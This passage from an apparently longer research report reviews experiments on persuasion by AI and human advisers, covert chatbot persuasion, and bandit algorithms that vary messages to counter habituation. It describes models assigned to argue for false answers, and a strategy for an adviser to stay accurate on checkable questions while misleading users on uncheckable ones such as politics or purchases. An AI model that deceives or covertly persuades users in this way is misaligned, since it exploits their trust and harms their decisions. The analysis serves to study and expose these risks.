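| **Student saw the correct answers** | 67% | 21% |
| **Student did not see them** | 38% | 48% |

Feedback produced a gap of 46 points between the two advisers. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser did slightly better, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Habituation cannot explain this pattern. In the first experiment, the helpful adviser won 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth, while the unhelpful adviser's success fell from 56% to 35%. Both had talked to students equally often, so repetition alone cannot have caused opposite changes. In the second experiment, where students got no feedback, the advisers' success showed no systematic change over the conversations. However, five short conversations in one sitting may be too few for habituation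 to appear, and the experiments can't show what happens after hundreds.

Some students in the third experiment received only a one-line hint from the adviser instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a wrong hint from an adviser that had earlier been right, and 6% followed one from an adviser that had earlier been wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may simply learn how well an adviser's answers predict the truth, as they would with a barometer, so a growing rapport isn't needed to explain the result.

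The transcripts also suggest that part of the decline Liu and colleagues found arose because the models conceded the argument more often as a session went on. They almost always did this when they had to defend something false. The share of conversations about false answers that ended in a concession rose from 1.9% in the first conversation of a session to 13.3% in the fifth. Advisers that conceded won 8% of disagreements, compared with 71% for those that did not.

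Together these figures imply a loss of roughly 7 points on false answers over five conversations and almost none on true ones. Claude lost about 6 points on false answers over the same number of questions. Some of the apparent growth in human resistance could therefore come from the model arguing less well as the chat gets longer. The similarity between the two losses may be a coincidence, because nearly half of the concessions in Jones and colleagues' experiments came from a single question. GPT-5, the newer model in their fourth experiment, conceded in none of 702 conversations, so users probably can't count on this protection for long.

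### Why distrust needs feedback

A simple calculation shows why feedback matters so much. Suppose that a user treats a new adviser as if it had already been right 8 times out of 10, and then adds every answer they are able to check:

expected reliability = (8 + *r*) / (10 + *r* + *w*)

Here *r* is the number of answers the user has found to be right and *w* is the number found to be wrong. Four errors lower the expected reliability from 80% to 57%, while four correct answers raise it only to 86%. If the user can't check any of the answers, *r* and *w* stay at zero and the estimate stays at 80%, however bad the advice is.

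Trust in the adviser started high and mostly fell, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and trust the adviser more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, while human advisers won 50%. This fits poorly with the idea that people are cautious towards strangers, but a chatbot may not seem like a stranger. Almost all participants who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, and they may have carried over trust they had built up in other chatbots.

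GPT-5's track record also mattered more than a human adviser's. With feedback, 90% of people gave in to GPT-5 if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was not significant. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers had likewise lowered their opinion of the models but not of the humans. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its past answers as a better guide to its next one. The human advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiment also explained themselves badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were defending the truth, which may have reduced the trust they earned by being right.

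The two teams seem to disagree about whether people can learn without feedback. Liu and colleagues revealed the correct answers only at the end of the study, but their quiz takers still became harder to mislead, probably because they could check more for themselves. They got 70% of the answers right when working alone, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. In the first two of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students got 49% right, about the same as guessing, and earned nothing for being right.

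Jones and colleagues had also removed an important clue, which is how often an adviser agrees with the student. They chose the first four questions so that each student had confidently got two right and two wrong. A helpful adviser agreed with the student's right answers and disagreed with the wrong ones, and an unhelpful adviser did the reverse, so both agreed with the student half the time. Outside the laboratory, people's firm beliefs are usually right more often than that, so they can recognise a bad adviser by how often it contradicts them.

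People can therefore use their own knowledge in place of an answer key, but they seem to need some knowledge of a subject to judge what an adviser says about it. This defence protects users least when they most need advice, since people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. In a pooled analysis of the four experiments, arguing for the truth gave models almost no advantage when people were 50% confident in their own answer, and an advantage of about 17 points when they were 90% confident.

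Even people who notice an adviser's falsehoods may not learn to distrust it. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, students without feedback accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet in the fifth conversation, those who had resisted an unhelpful adviser's falsehoods gave in to it as often as students whose adviser had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

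Some everyday advice does come with quick feedback. Code runs or crashes, and a train leaves at the stated time or it does not. Jones and colleagues list three ways in which feedback on other decisions falls short:

- **It comes late.** A person may wait years to find out whether advice about a pension, a diet or a career was any good.
- **It has many causes.** An applicant who does not get the job cannot tell whether the chatbot's edits to the application were to blame.
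- **It never comes.** No result settles who was right in a family quarrel, what caused a war or which party deserves a vote.

Even after feedback, people also keep some trust that the adviser hasn't earned. Students in the first experiment who had watched the unhelpful adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still gave in to it on a question they were unsure about. An adviser that is always wrong about two-option questions is very useful, because people can do the opposite of what it recommends.

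The students also could not tell why the adviser had been wrong. They rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and an instruction to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely. Sperber and Mercier treat competence and good will as separate questions because they call for different precautions. An adviser who makes mistakes is most dangerous on hard questions, while one with a hidden purpose may answer those very well and be dangerous only when that purpose is at stake.

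Neither team measured how long the distrust lasts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the direct effect of persuasion fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 within 5 to 10 months. If distrust fades too, a bad adviser might regain influence just by waiting.

### Four weeks of argument

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults who each had one conversation a week for four weeks with one of four language models. Each person kept the same model and discussed the same topic throughout, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated on a 100-point scale how strong they still found their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

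*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that participants' convictions were stable. Their ratings typically moved by about 10 points from one week to the next, and people who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. But many participants reported that the conversations had changed their views, often giving scores between 60 and 90.

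The researchers interpret reported change as a sense of having been influenced, which can occur without a lasting change of mind. Participants may also have reported change out of politeness towards a partner who had made some good points. People who trusted language models more reported more change. So did people who enjoy effortful thinking, even though such people were harder to persuade in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps they notice and report small changes in their views that others miss, which would make self-reports a poor guide to who is easily influenced.

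The stable convictions are also hard to interpret. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the ratings would miss any persuasion during it. The study had no comparison group that talked about something else or to nobody. Without one, stable ratings could mean that the models had no effect, or that they sustained an opinion that would otherwise have faded, as repeated messages did in the climate experiment described earlier.

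The models were set up to argue with participants rather than win them over. A hidden instruction in the first turn asked the models to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, and later instructions told them to be brief and never to let the participant change the subject. The website also offered participants ready-made challenges, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" The study is therefore closer to a test of guided argument over four weeks than of persuasion.

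Talk2AI's final data include only the 770 of 2,644 registrants who completed every session and passed the quality checks, so anyone who came to distrust the model and left is missing. The researchers measured trust before every conversation, but their analysis treats it as a fixed trait and can't show whether experience with a model changed it. Talk2AI shows that people can argue with a chatbot for a month without reporting weaker convictions. It offers little evidence about habituation or learned distrust, because it can't show that the models influenced people in the first place.

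### Right where it can be checked

In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, students were misled most often when their adviser had been right four times and they knew it. Seeing the correct answers reduced the share of students who followed a bad adviser into an error from 48% to 21%, but raised the share who followed a previously good adviser into one from 38% to 67%. Feedback teaches people to trust an adviser's record, which protects them only if the adviser keeps behaving as before.

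An adviser can therefore keep a user's trust while misleading them, as long as it is reliable on everything the user can check. In the calculation above, an adviser with 50 confirmed right answers and no confirmed errors has an expected reliability of 97%. A hundred false claims about politics or investments would not lower that figure if the user never found out they were false. A company would get the same result, even without planning to, if it made its chatbot accurate on practical questions, because customers notice mistakes there, and let advertisers influence its recommendations.

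Users could protect themselves by keeping a separate record of an adviser's reliability on each subject. Someone can trust a mechanic about brakes without trusting them about vaccines, for example. But the adviser would start afresh on every new subject, and participants in these experiments began with a high level of trust. The record for politics would also stay nearly empty, because hardly anything would count as a confirmed error.

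The experiments test only the first part of this idea. They show that a good record on four questions makes people more likely to accept a false answer to a fifth. This was also true in the first experiment, where 96% of students accepted a false answer from an adviser that had always been right, and 71% accepted one from an adviser that had been right half the time. But the fifth question was always of the same kind as the others, and anyone could look up the answer. No adviser used a record in physics to influence a vote or a purchase, and all five conversations took place in one session.

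The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to testing the full idea. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks before it began to argue covertly about universal basic income, a question with no right answer to check against. Over those four weeks, their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The covert arguments then had very little effect, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

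The same chatbot was more influential when people had to discuss the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk to it about social media, and some got a version that presented social media favourably. Those participants' opinions became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations compared with people who had a balanced version, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. But no group heard the same arguments from a chatbot that was new to them or one they had reason to distrust, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from built-up trust in the chatbot.

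## How an algorithm can track one person's habituation

People can tire of an app's reminders even if they have never caught it making a mistake. Some engineers who design such apps have therefore written algorithms that estimate how far a user has habituated to each message and use that estimate to choose the next one. These algorithms express in equations step three of the four-step argument, that an adaptive system removes the sameness. Researchers can use the equations to calculate how much varying the messages helps and what that benefit depends on.

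### Slot machines that wear out

The algorithms belong to a family called bandits, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, compares the problem to that of a gambler in a room full of slot machines, some of which pay out more often than others. The gambler tries many machines, keeps track of the winnings and gradually moves to the best ones. For Duolingo, the machines are different practice reminders, and a win is a learner completing a lesson.

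Every bandit algorithm has to divide its choices between trying options to learn about them and using the one that seems best. An upper-confidence rule scores each option by the highest average reward that is still plausible given the data, so an option tried only twice gets another chance. Thompson sampling randomly draws one plausible value for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. Both methods gradually settle on the best option.

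That works well if the odds never change, or if each advertisement goes to a new visitor. But if all the messages go to one person, repeating a favourite weakens its effect. Suppose a message has an effect of 10 on the first day, and the effect falls by a fifth with each further daily sending. Its average effect over ten days is 4.5, but on the eleventh day its effect would be only 1.1. If a week's rest then restored most of the effect, it would be 8.1. The average is therefore a poor forecast in either case.

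Some earlier bandit algorithms handle changing rewards by giving old results less weight or dropping them. They suit changes that come from outside, such as the weather turning cold, but they cannot represent a decline that their own choices cause.

### A hidden state for each message

Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, built that cause into their model, which they call ROGUE, for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". Each message has a state *x*, which the algorithm cannot observe and which changes from one occasion to the next:

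*x*(*t* + 1) = proj(*A* *x*(*t*) + *B* sent(*t*) + *K*)

Here sent(*t*) is 1 if that message goes out at time *t* and 0 otherwise. *A* sets how much of the state carries over, *B* sets how much sending the message shifts it, and *K* shifts it by a constant amount at every step. The function proj keeps the state within fixed limits. The expected response to the message is *g*(*θ*, *x*), where *θ* is the part of its appeal that repetition does not change.

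An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how this works:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 0.8 *x*(*t*) + 1 if the message is sent

effect = 10 − 2*x*

In this version *x* measures habituation and starts at zero. A fifth of it wears off each day, and each message sent adds 1. If the same message goes out every day, *x* rises from 0 to 1, 1.8 and 2.44, while the effect falls from 10 to 8, 6.4 and 5.1, as in the ten-day example above. *x* levels off at 5, where the daily loss of 0.2*x* equals the 1 added each day, and the effect is then 0.

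Now suppose that the sender has five equally good messages and uses them in rotation. Each goes out every fifth day. If *x* is a message's state just before it goes out, its state five days later is

0.8⁵*x* + 0.8⁴

because the old habituation has faded for five days and the newly added 1 has faded for four. Once the rotation has settled down, this must equal *x* again, which gives *x* = 0.4096 / (1 − 0.3277), or about 0.61. The effect of each message is then 10 − 2 × 0.61, or about 8.8. One message sent daily ends up achieving nothing, while five in rotation keep nearly all of their original effect.

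### Working out the state from the responses

A real algorithm measures only the person's responses, and a weak response has more than one possible explanation. Suppose the starting effect, which was 10 in the example, is now an unknown *θ*, and the person's first response is 6. The message may be mediocre (*θ* = 6, *x* = 0), or it may be a strong message that the person has already heard too often (*θ* = 10, *x* = 2).

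If the message goes out again the next day, the first explanation predicts a response of 4 and the second predicts 4.8. After a long rest, they predict 6 and 10, which are much easier to tell apart.

Mintz and colleagues assume that the algorithm already knows *A*, *B* and *K*, so it only has to estimate *θ* and the starting state. Because the algorithm has a record of everything it sent, a guess at those two numbers determines every later value of *x*. The algorithm can compute these values for each guess and keep the guess that makes the observed responses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of responses, so halving the error takes about four times as many responses.

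For each message, the algorithm calculates today's expected response under every combination of *θ* and starting state that is still plausible given the data. The highest of these is the message's score, and the algorithm sends the message with the highest score. While a message goes unsent, its predicted state recovers and its score rises until the algorithm sends it again.

Researchers judge such algorithms by their regret, which is the reward lost compared with an oracle that knows every state and parameter. An ordinary bandit that faces habituation has linear regret, meaning that it keeps losing about the same amount every day. Mintz and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the regret of their algorithm grows no faster than the logarithm of time. If the total loss were 50 points by day 100, it would reach 100 points by day 10,000 with logarithmic growth and 5,000 with linear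 growth.

Sending ten thousand messages at one a day would take 27 years, so the theorem matters less to an app designer than performance over a few months. The rule with the proven guarantee is also too cautious in practice, and the researchers used a tuned version in their simulations that lacks the same guarantee.

In the first simulation, the algorithms made 20,000 choices between two messages that habituated and recovered at different speeds. The ordinary upper-confidence algorithm settled on one message, and its regret grew linearly with the number of choices. Two algorithms for changing rewards did worse than picking at random, because they are designed for rewards that change rarely and independently of the algorithm's choices.

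The second simulation used step counts from a weight-loss trial in which 30 adults at risk of diabetes received a daily message on their phones. The messages fell into five categories, such as building confidence, knowledge and social support. Mintz and colleagues fitted a model to the patients for whom they had data and simulated 1,000 days of messages for each. Their algorithm produced about 1,000 more steps a day than the next best one, or roughly half a mile of walking. The journal version, *Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, reports similar success with a simpler algorithm that usually picks the message that looks best and occasionally picks one at random.

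The extra half-mile comes from simulated patients, whose behaviour followed ROGUE's own equations. The comparison therefore shows how much an algorithm gains if people habituate in the way it assumes, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### When messages resemble one another

One of those assumptions is that sending one message does not increase habituation to any other. Receiving "Time for your walk" yesterday would then not weaken someone's response to "How about a walk?" today. That is hard to believe, because habituation readily generalises to similar stimuli.

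The example can include generalisation if each sending adds 1 to the message's own state and a smaller amount *s*, the spillover, to the state of each of the other four. It helps to split the additions into two parts. All five messages gain *s* every day, whichever one goes out, and the one that does go out gains a further 1 − *s*. The shared part builds up exactly as it would for a single message sent daily, and levels off at 5*s*. The individual part behaves like the rotation without spillover, and levels off at 0.61(1 − *s*). Just before a message goes out, its state is therefore

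*x* = 5*s* + 0.61(1 − *s*)

With a spillover of 0.5, the state is 2.5 + 0.3, or 2.8, and the effect falls from 8.8 to about 4.4. With full spillover (*s* = 1), the state is 5 and the effect is 0, the same as if the sender had repeated one message. The effect is 8.8 × (1 − *s*), so each 0.1 increase in spillover removes a tenth of what rotation gained.

With full spillover, varying the messages doesn't help, but leaving gaps between them still does. A sender who wrote every other day would get an effect of about 5.6 per message, or 2.8 a day on average. That is much less than 8.8, but daily messages would have no effect.

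Whether an adaptive system can overcome habituation therefore depends heavily on how far habituation to one message spreads to others. ROGUE sets this spread at zero, which lets the algorithm model each message separately. Five messages have 20 possible spillovers between them and fifty have 2,450, far too many to estimate from one response a day. Mintz and colleagues also point out that finding the best policy is generally intractable for large problems in which any choice may change the rewards of all the options.

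Grouping messages into categories is a rough compromise. In the step-count simulation, each category had one habituation state, so two messages about confidence shared all their habituation, while a message about confidence and one about knowledge shared none. A designer who groups messages by topic is guessing that users group them the same way, but a user who sees every message as nagging puts them all in one category.

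### One count for every prompt

The algorithm for HeartSteps, an app that encourages people with raised blood pressure to walk, makes nearly the opposite assumption. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe how it decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's situation. It keeps a running total called the dosage:

*X*(*t* + 1) = 0.95 *X*(*t*) + 1 if a prompt was sent since the last decision

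The dosage starts at zero and would approach 20 if a prompt went out before every decision. Without prompts, it halves in just under three days. All prompts add to the same total, whatever their wording, so the algorithm can lower it only by not sending prompts. This resembles the example with full spillover.

Liao and colleagues use the dosage mainly to estimate the delayed negative effects of a prompt. In an earlier study of 37 adults, suggestions had less immediate effect when the recent dosage was high, and later activity was lower too. An algorithm based only on the next half-hour would therefore send too many suggestions. HeartSteps compares the expected gain in steps with a penalty for these delayed effects. It uses Thompson sampling, which sets the probability of sending a suggestion to the probability that the gain exceeds the penalty, within limits that keep it away from 0 and 1.

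The dosage records what the app has done, so two users who received the same prompts at the same times have the same dosage, even if one enjoys the prompts and the other is about to delete the app. The algorithm can learn that the two respond differently, but the dosage fades at a fixed rate of 0.95 for both. Liao and colleagues count engagement and burden among the things the app cannot observe.

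### Reminders that recover

Duolingo's algorithm, often called a recovering bandit, tracks individual reminders instead. The company analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and found that those a learner had never seen were especially effective, but that the novelty wore off. An ordinary bandit would have found the best reminder and kept sending it. The engineers therefore lowered the score of any reminder the learner had seen recently, and let the score recover over time.

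The algorithm uses the app's forgetting curve for vocabulary, which models how people forget foreign words, to set how quickly a reminder becomes usable again. This is convenient, but it assumes that a message regains its force as the memory of it fades. A learner might remember a joke well and still enjoy it a month later, or forget the exact words of a reminder and still find the next one tiresome.

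Duolingo also had to avoid crediting reminders for lessons that learners would have done anyway. People who have practised every day for months usually complete a lesson whichever reminder they get, so reminders sent to them look more effective than they are. The company therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. Any algorithm that learns from responses needs a similar correction, or it will overrate messages sent to people who were already likely to act.

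### The best choice today and the best plan

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) covers a different use, recommending songs, restaurants and other things that people enjoy less if they have them too often. It models this loss of enjoyment, which this report calls hedonic adaptation, by giving each item a satiation level that jumps when the person consumes the item and then fades, with some random variation. Unlike ROGUE, its algorithm is not given in advance the rates at which the person tires of each item and recovers from it.

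They proved that if all items are identical and there is no random variation, the best schedule is a simple rotation. The five-message example without spillover meets these conditions, so no algorithm that sends a message every day could beat 8.8 in the long run. A fixed system could follow that rotation without learning anything about its user. An adaptive system can do better only where messages or people differ, for instance because some appeals are stronger or one user recovers in two days and another in two weeks.

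When items do differ, choosing the best one each day can backfire. Suppose, in a simplified version of an example from the paper, that a weak message has an effect of 4 when fresh and a strong one has an effect of 7. The strong message's effect falls to 5 if it was also sent the day before, and to 4 if it was sent on both previous days. After one day's rest, it returns to 6. An algorithm that picks the best message each day sends the strong one on the first two days, and on the third day either message has an effect of 4, for a total of 16. Sending the weak message on the second day instead gives 7 + 4 + 6, or 17. ROGUE's rule compares only today's expected responses, so it could miss this kind of plan.

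Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm that first shows a person each item repeatedly to estimate how quickly they tire of it, then plans several steps ahead. The drawback is that the repetition needed for these estimates bores the person.

Repetition can help at first and hurt later, as it did for liking and for Cacioppo and Petty's students. Agrawal and Tulabandula (2020), in *Learning by Repetition*, account for this with a bandit model in which a recommendation works well only after a certain number of recent showings, but loses effect if the user sees it too often. An algorithm that expects only decline might drop a new slogan after two showings, just before it became familiar enough to work.

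### Adapting to one person and learning about many

Researchers who run trials want an algorithm to help each participant, but they also want to know which messages work on average. These aims conflict because an algorithm that quickly stops sending messages that seem weak collects little data about them. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) adapts ROGUE to micro-randomised trials, which randomise each person again at every occasion when a message could be sent.

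This version of the algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which gives every message some probability of being chosen, and keeps each probability between a floor and a ceiling. With a floor of 10%, for example, it would still send a message about one time in ten even if that message looked poor. Some participants therefore miss out on a better message, but the limits leave enough data to detect an average effect.

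Li and colleagues use a single number for each state to keep the statistics manageable. They treat a message's basic effect as the same for everyone and let habituation differ from person to person. This lets them distinguish a message that never worked from one that worked until people had seen it too often. Both produce poor results, and a simple average would mix them up.

The guarantee for this version is weaker than logarithmic regret. Total regret grows at most in proportion to *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of choices, so the upper limit on average regret per choice halves only when the number of choices grows sixteenfold. In tests on data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, the method had lower regret than existing algorithms, and the limits on the probabilities preserved statistical power with little loss of performance.

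### When every message is new

All these algorithms choose from a list of messages. A language model can write a new message each time, and *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) recommends this to break habituation, with the same intention appearing at different times as a reminder, a suggestion or an appeal to curiosity. But if every message is new, the algorithm has no record of how people responded to that message before.

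In *Generator-Mediated Bandits*, Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025) separate the instruction given to a language model from the text it writes. The algorithm picks one of several instructions, such as a request for an encouraging message about walking. The model writes a text, which will differ each time even if the instruction is the same, and the user responds to it. The algorithm then reduces the text to a short list of numbers and learns how responses depend on them. If an instruction to be encouraging happens to produce a stern message that works, the algorithm can learn something about sternness, whereas a standard bandit would credit encouragement.

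The algorithm also has to learn what kinds of text each instruction tends to produce. It can do this in advance by having the language model write thousands of messages that nobody receives. It can then use people's responses to learn what persuades them, which is harder. In simulations by Brooks and colleagues, their method learned faster than standard bandits. Its success depends on whether the numbers describing the text capture what people respond to.

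The basic model has no state for habituation, but its numerical summaries of texts could be used to add one. Each message could add more to the habituation state of texts with similar summaries than to that of texts with different ones. A single rule based on the distance between summaries would then replace the thousands of separate spillovers, much as Gershman's model uses the distance between stimuli. The rule would still fail if the summaries recorded tone and topic but users were responding to the messages' purpose.

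In the worked example, an unlimited supply of new messages would add little for a sender who already has five. A new message has no habituation of its own, but 5*s* carries over from the messages before it, so its effect is 10 × (1 − *s*). Without spillover, the effect rises from 8.8 with five rotating messages to 10. With a spillover of 0.5, it rises from 4.4 to 5, and with full spillover it does not rise at all. A language model would help much more if it could write messages that people experience as different in kind, because that would lower *s*.

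Language models may not vary their approach much on their own. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) let a model choose among four techniques for motivating people to exercise. It stressed the benefits of exercise in 60% to 70% of its messages and changed only the wording, the kind of change Schumann and colleagues called cosmetic variation. When a bandit algorithm chose the technique and the model only wrote the text, the four techniques appeared more evenly, so the messages varied more in substance.

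### What the response does not reveal

A bandit learns only from the reward its designers chose. HeartSteps counts steps in the half-hour after a decision, Duolingo counts completed lessons, and the bandit that Hofer and colleagues used learned from ratings of helpfulness from 1 to 5. None of these measures belief, which repetition can strengthen even as attention fades. In that case the algorithm would detect a weakening response and replace the message, but it would have no data on how much the message had already strengthened belief.

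An algorithm can also have very low regret in the technical sense while its users regret many of their choices. If a shopping app counts purchases, a purchase the buyer wishes they had never made counts as much as one they are happy with, unless the designers subtract returns or ask people later.

A falling response also does not reveal its cause. The user may have habituated, recognised a sales tactic, stopped trusting the sender, caught flu or already gone for a walk. ROGUE models a decline after repeated sending as an effect of the state *x*, so it predicts that the response will recover with rest. In the example, the response to a message sent ten days running should climb from 1.1 back to 8.1 after a week without messages. If the response fell because the user recognised a sales tactic, it may stay at 1.1.

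That failure to recover is a useful clue, but the basic model cannot use it properly because it treats *θ* as constant. It cannot represent a person who was open to an appeal in March but had learned to resist it by April. An algorithm using this model would keep resting the message and trying it again, and would only gradually lower its estimate of the appeal's strength, as if the appeal had always been weak. A designer could let *θ* change too, but the algorithm would then need more responses to distinguish a lasting change of mind from slow recovery. A conversational system has another source of evidence, because a user who is tired of being sold things may say so.

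## Field trials of varied and adaptive messages

Designers have tried to slow habituation in real people with methods ranging from changing a warning's colour to letting an algorithm choose each person's messages for months.

### Warnings that change their appearance

With security warnings, habituation harms users, so a designer who varies the message is protecting them.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Activity fell much less for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance. But early studies of this kind covered only a single session, so they could not show what happens after a night's rest.

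Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes while they looked at warnings. Each person was scanned at the same time each day for five days. Half of the 40 warnings always looked the same. The other half came in four versions, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Each warning appeared four times a day, and participants rated how serious it was.

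People's eyes came to rest an average of 9.1 times per image on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Within a day, each further showing of an unchanging warning reduced that number by about 0.31, compared with 0.20 for a changing one. Across the week, the reductions per showing were 0.115 and 0.091, respectively. Variety slowed the decline by about a third within a day but only about a fifth over the week. One likely reason is that all four versions appeared every day, so none was new after the first day.

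Attention partly recovered overnight. The first showing of a warning each day drew 0.37 more fixations on average than the last showing the day before. The brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth. Attention recovered no more for warnings that changed than for warnings that stayed the same, so variety and rest seem to have helped separately.

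To test behaviour, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Each weekday, the students picked three apps from an online store, installed them and ranked them. The researchers had built the store but told the students it was independent. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app required. The students were told to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

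One group of 55 students always saw the same notice design. The other 47 students saw 16 designs, half of them animated, in sets of four that changed every four days. Both groups initially rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the students who saw changing designs rejected 76%, and those who saw the same design rejected 55%. Varying the design prevented about two-thirds of the decline, or 21 of 32 percentage points.

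The permissions on the notice differed from app to app in both groups. Students who saw the unchanging design increasingly missed or ignored this new information, apparently because their habituation to the design had spread to the content.

Learned distrust may also have contributed, since none of the forbidden apps did any harm and students could have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had this experience, yet the group with changing notices kept rejecting most of the forbidden apps. This is good evidence that the notices' appearance mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the decline in either group came from habituation.

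The task was also unusually well suited to varied messages. The students already knew which apps to refuse and stood to lose course credit if they recommended too many dangerous ones, so they mainly had to notice the permission. Persuaders often also have to change what people want.

### Prompts to get up and walk

Following an exercise app's suggestions takes more effort than refusing a download. The first version of *HeartSteps*, the walking app whose later algorithm counts recent prompts, was simpler and chose at random whether to send one. In *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019), 44 adults used it for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to break up a spell of sitting, or nothing.

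A walking suggestion increased steps in the next half-hour by 24% on average (59 steps). At the start of the trial, the increase was 107% (271 steps). The average was less than a quarter of the starting effect, which implies that most of the benefit disappeared well before the six-week trial ended. Suggestions to sit less had no detectable effect.

*Daily Motivational Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in University Students* (Figueroa, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in 93 students over six weeks. At first, sending a student a text added 729 steps to the day compared with sending nothing, but this effect also shrank over time. The early gain seemed to come from motivational messages, although their effect on its own narrowly missed statistical significance. Messages that told students how much they had walked did not help.

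A much larger stock of messages did not clearly solve the problem. In *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, Atluri, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analysed a six-month trial with 108 heart patients who wore smartwatches. The researchers had written 284 texts about activity and matched them to the time of day, the weather and the patient's stage of rehabilitation. Patients received slightly less than one text a day, so no text was repeated often.

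In the first 30 days, a text raised the step count over the next hour by 17% among patients with a Fitbit and by 10% among patients with an Apple Watch, though the Apple Watch result was not quite statistically significant. After that, the results differed between the two devices. Adding the patient's name to the text made no significant difference with either device.

These trials show that effects can fade even when the wording changes. Habituation spreading from one prompt to the next could explain this, but people who sign up for an exercise study may also be keenest in the first week, and a prompt adds less once someone has already fitted a walk into their day. None of the three trials had a group that received the same message throughout, so they can't show how much variety slowed the fading.

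### When variety makes no difference, or drives people away

*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) compared a fixed message with new ones in *Drink Less*, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. The app had sent its users the same message every day, "Please complete your mood and drinks diary". The researchers wrote 30 alternatives that recommended different parts of the app. Each evening for 30 days, 350 new users each had a 30% chance of getting the old message, a 30% chance of getting one of the new ones and a 40% chance of getting nothing.

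A notification made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app within the hour, and the old message worked about as well as the new ones. The effect did not change significantly over the month. At first sight, these results are evidence against both habituation and the value of varying the message.

The comparison was a mild test of repetition, however. People received the old message on only about nine evenings, with new messages and silent evenings in between. The new messages were also similar to one another, since each told users that some feature of the app "can help you drink less". And the researchers had planned to recruit 1,200 people for this part of the trial to detect a change over time, so with 350 they could easily have missed one.

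Bell and colleagues also compared how long people kept using the app. Some users got the old message every morning, and others got no notifications. Neither group stopped using the app significantly sooner or later than the people who got the random mixture. A notification could get someone to open the app that evening without making them more likely to be using it a few weeks later.

Variety can even make people quit sooner. HabitLab is a tool that helps people spend less time on distracting websites. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018), in *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, found that rotating between interventions made the tool more effective at reducing time on the sites, but also led more people to uninstall it. Adding a short explanation of the rotation when it happened halved these losses.

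A company that tracks only the people who remain would see the benefit of rotation but not the departures it causes. The explanation's success suggests that people disliked unexplained change more than change itself. A persuader who varies messages to get round habituation might not want to explain the changes, because doing so could draw attention to the attempt.

### Does adaptation add anything to variety?

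Most of these apps chose among their messages at random. To test whether an adaptive system does better, researchers need a comparison group that receives equally varied messages without the adaptation. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a 24-week trial that included such a group. The trial had 168 participants with diabetes and symptoms of depression.

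One group received daily texts whose type and timing a bandit algorithm chose, using each person's step counts and the messages they had already received. A second group received texts from the same collection at random. The third answered a weekly question about their mood and received no daily texts. Aguilera and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's daily steps:

| | Steps at the start | Steps after 24 weeks | Increase |
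|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm chose the texts** | 3,197 | 3,803 | 19% |
| **Random texts** | 3,698 | 3,757 | 1.6% |
| **Weekly question only** | 3,480 | 3,616 | 3.9% |

The algorithm's group improved significantly faster than either of the others, while randomly varied messages did no better than a weekly question. Taken alone, the increases look like strong evidence for adaptation.

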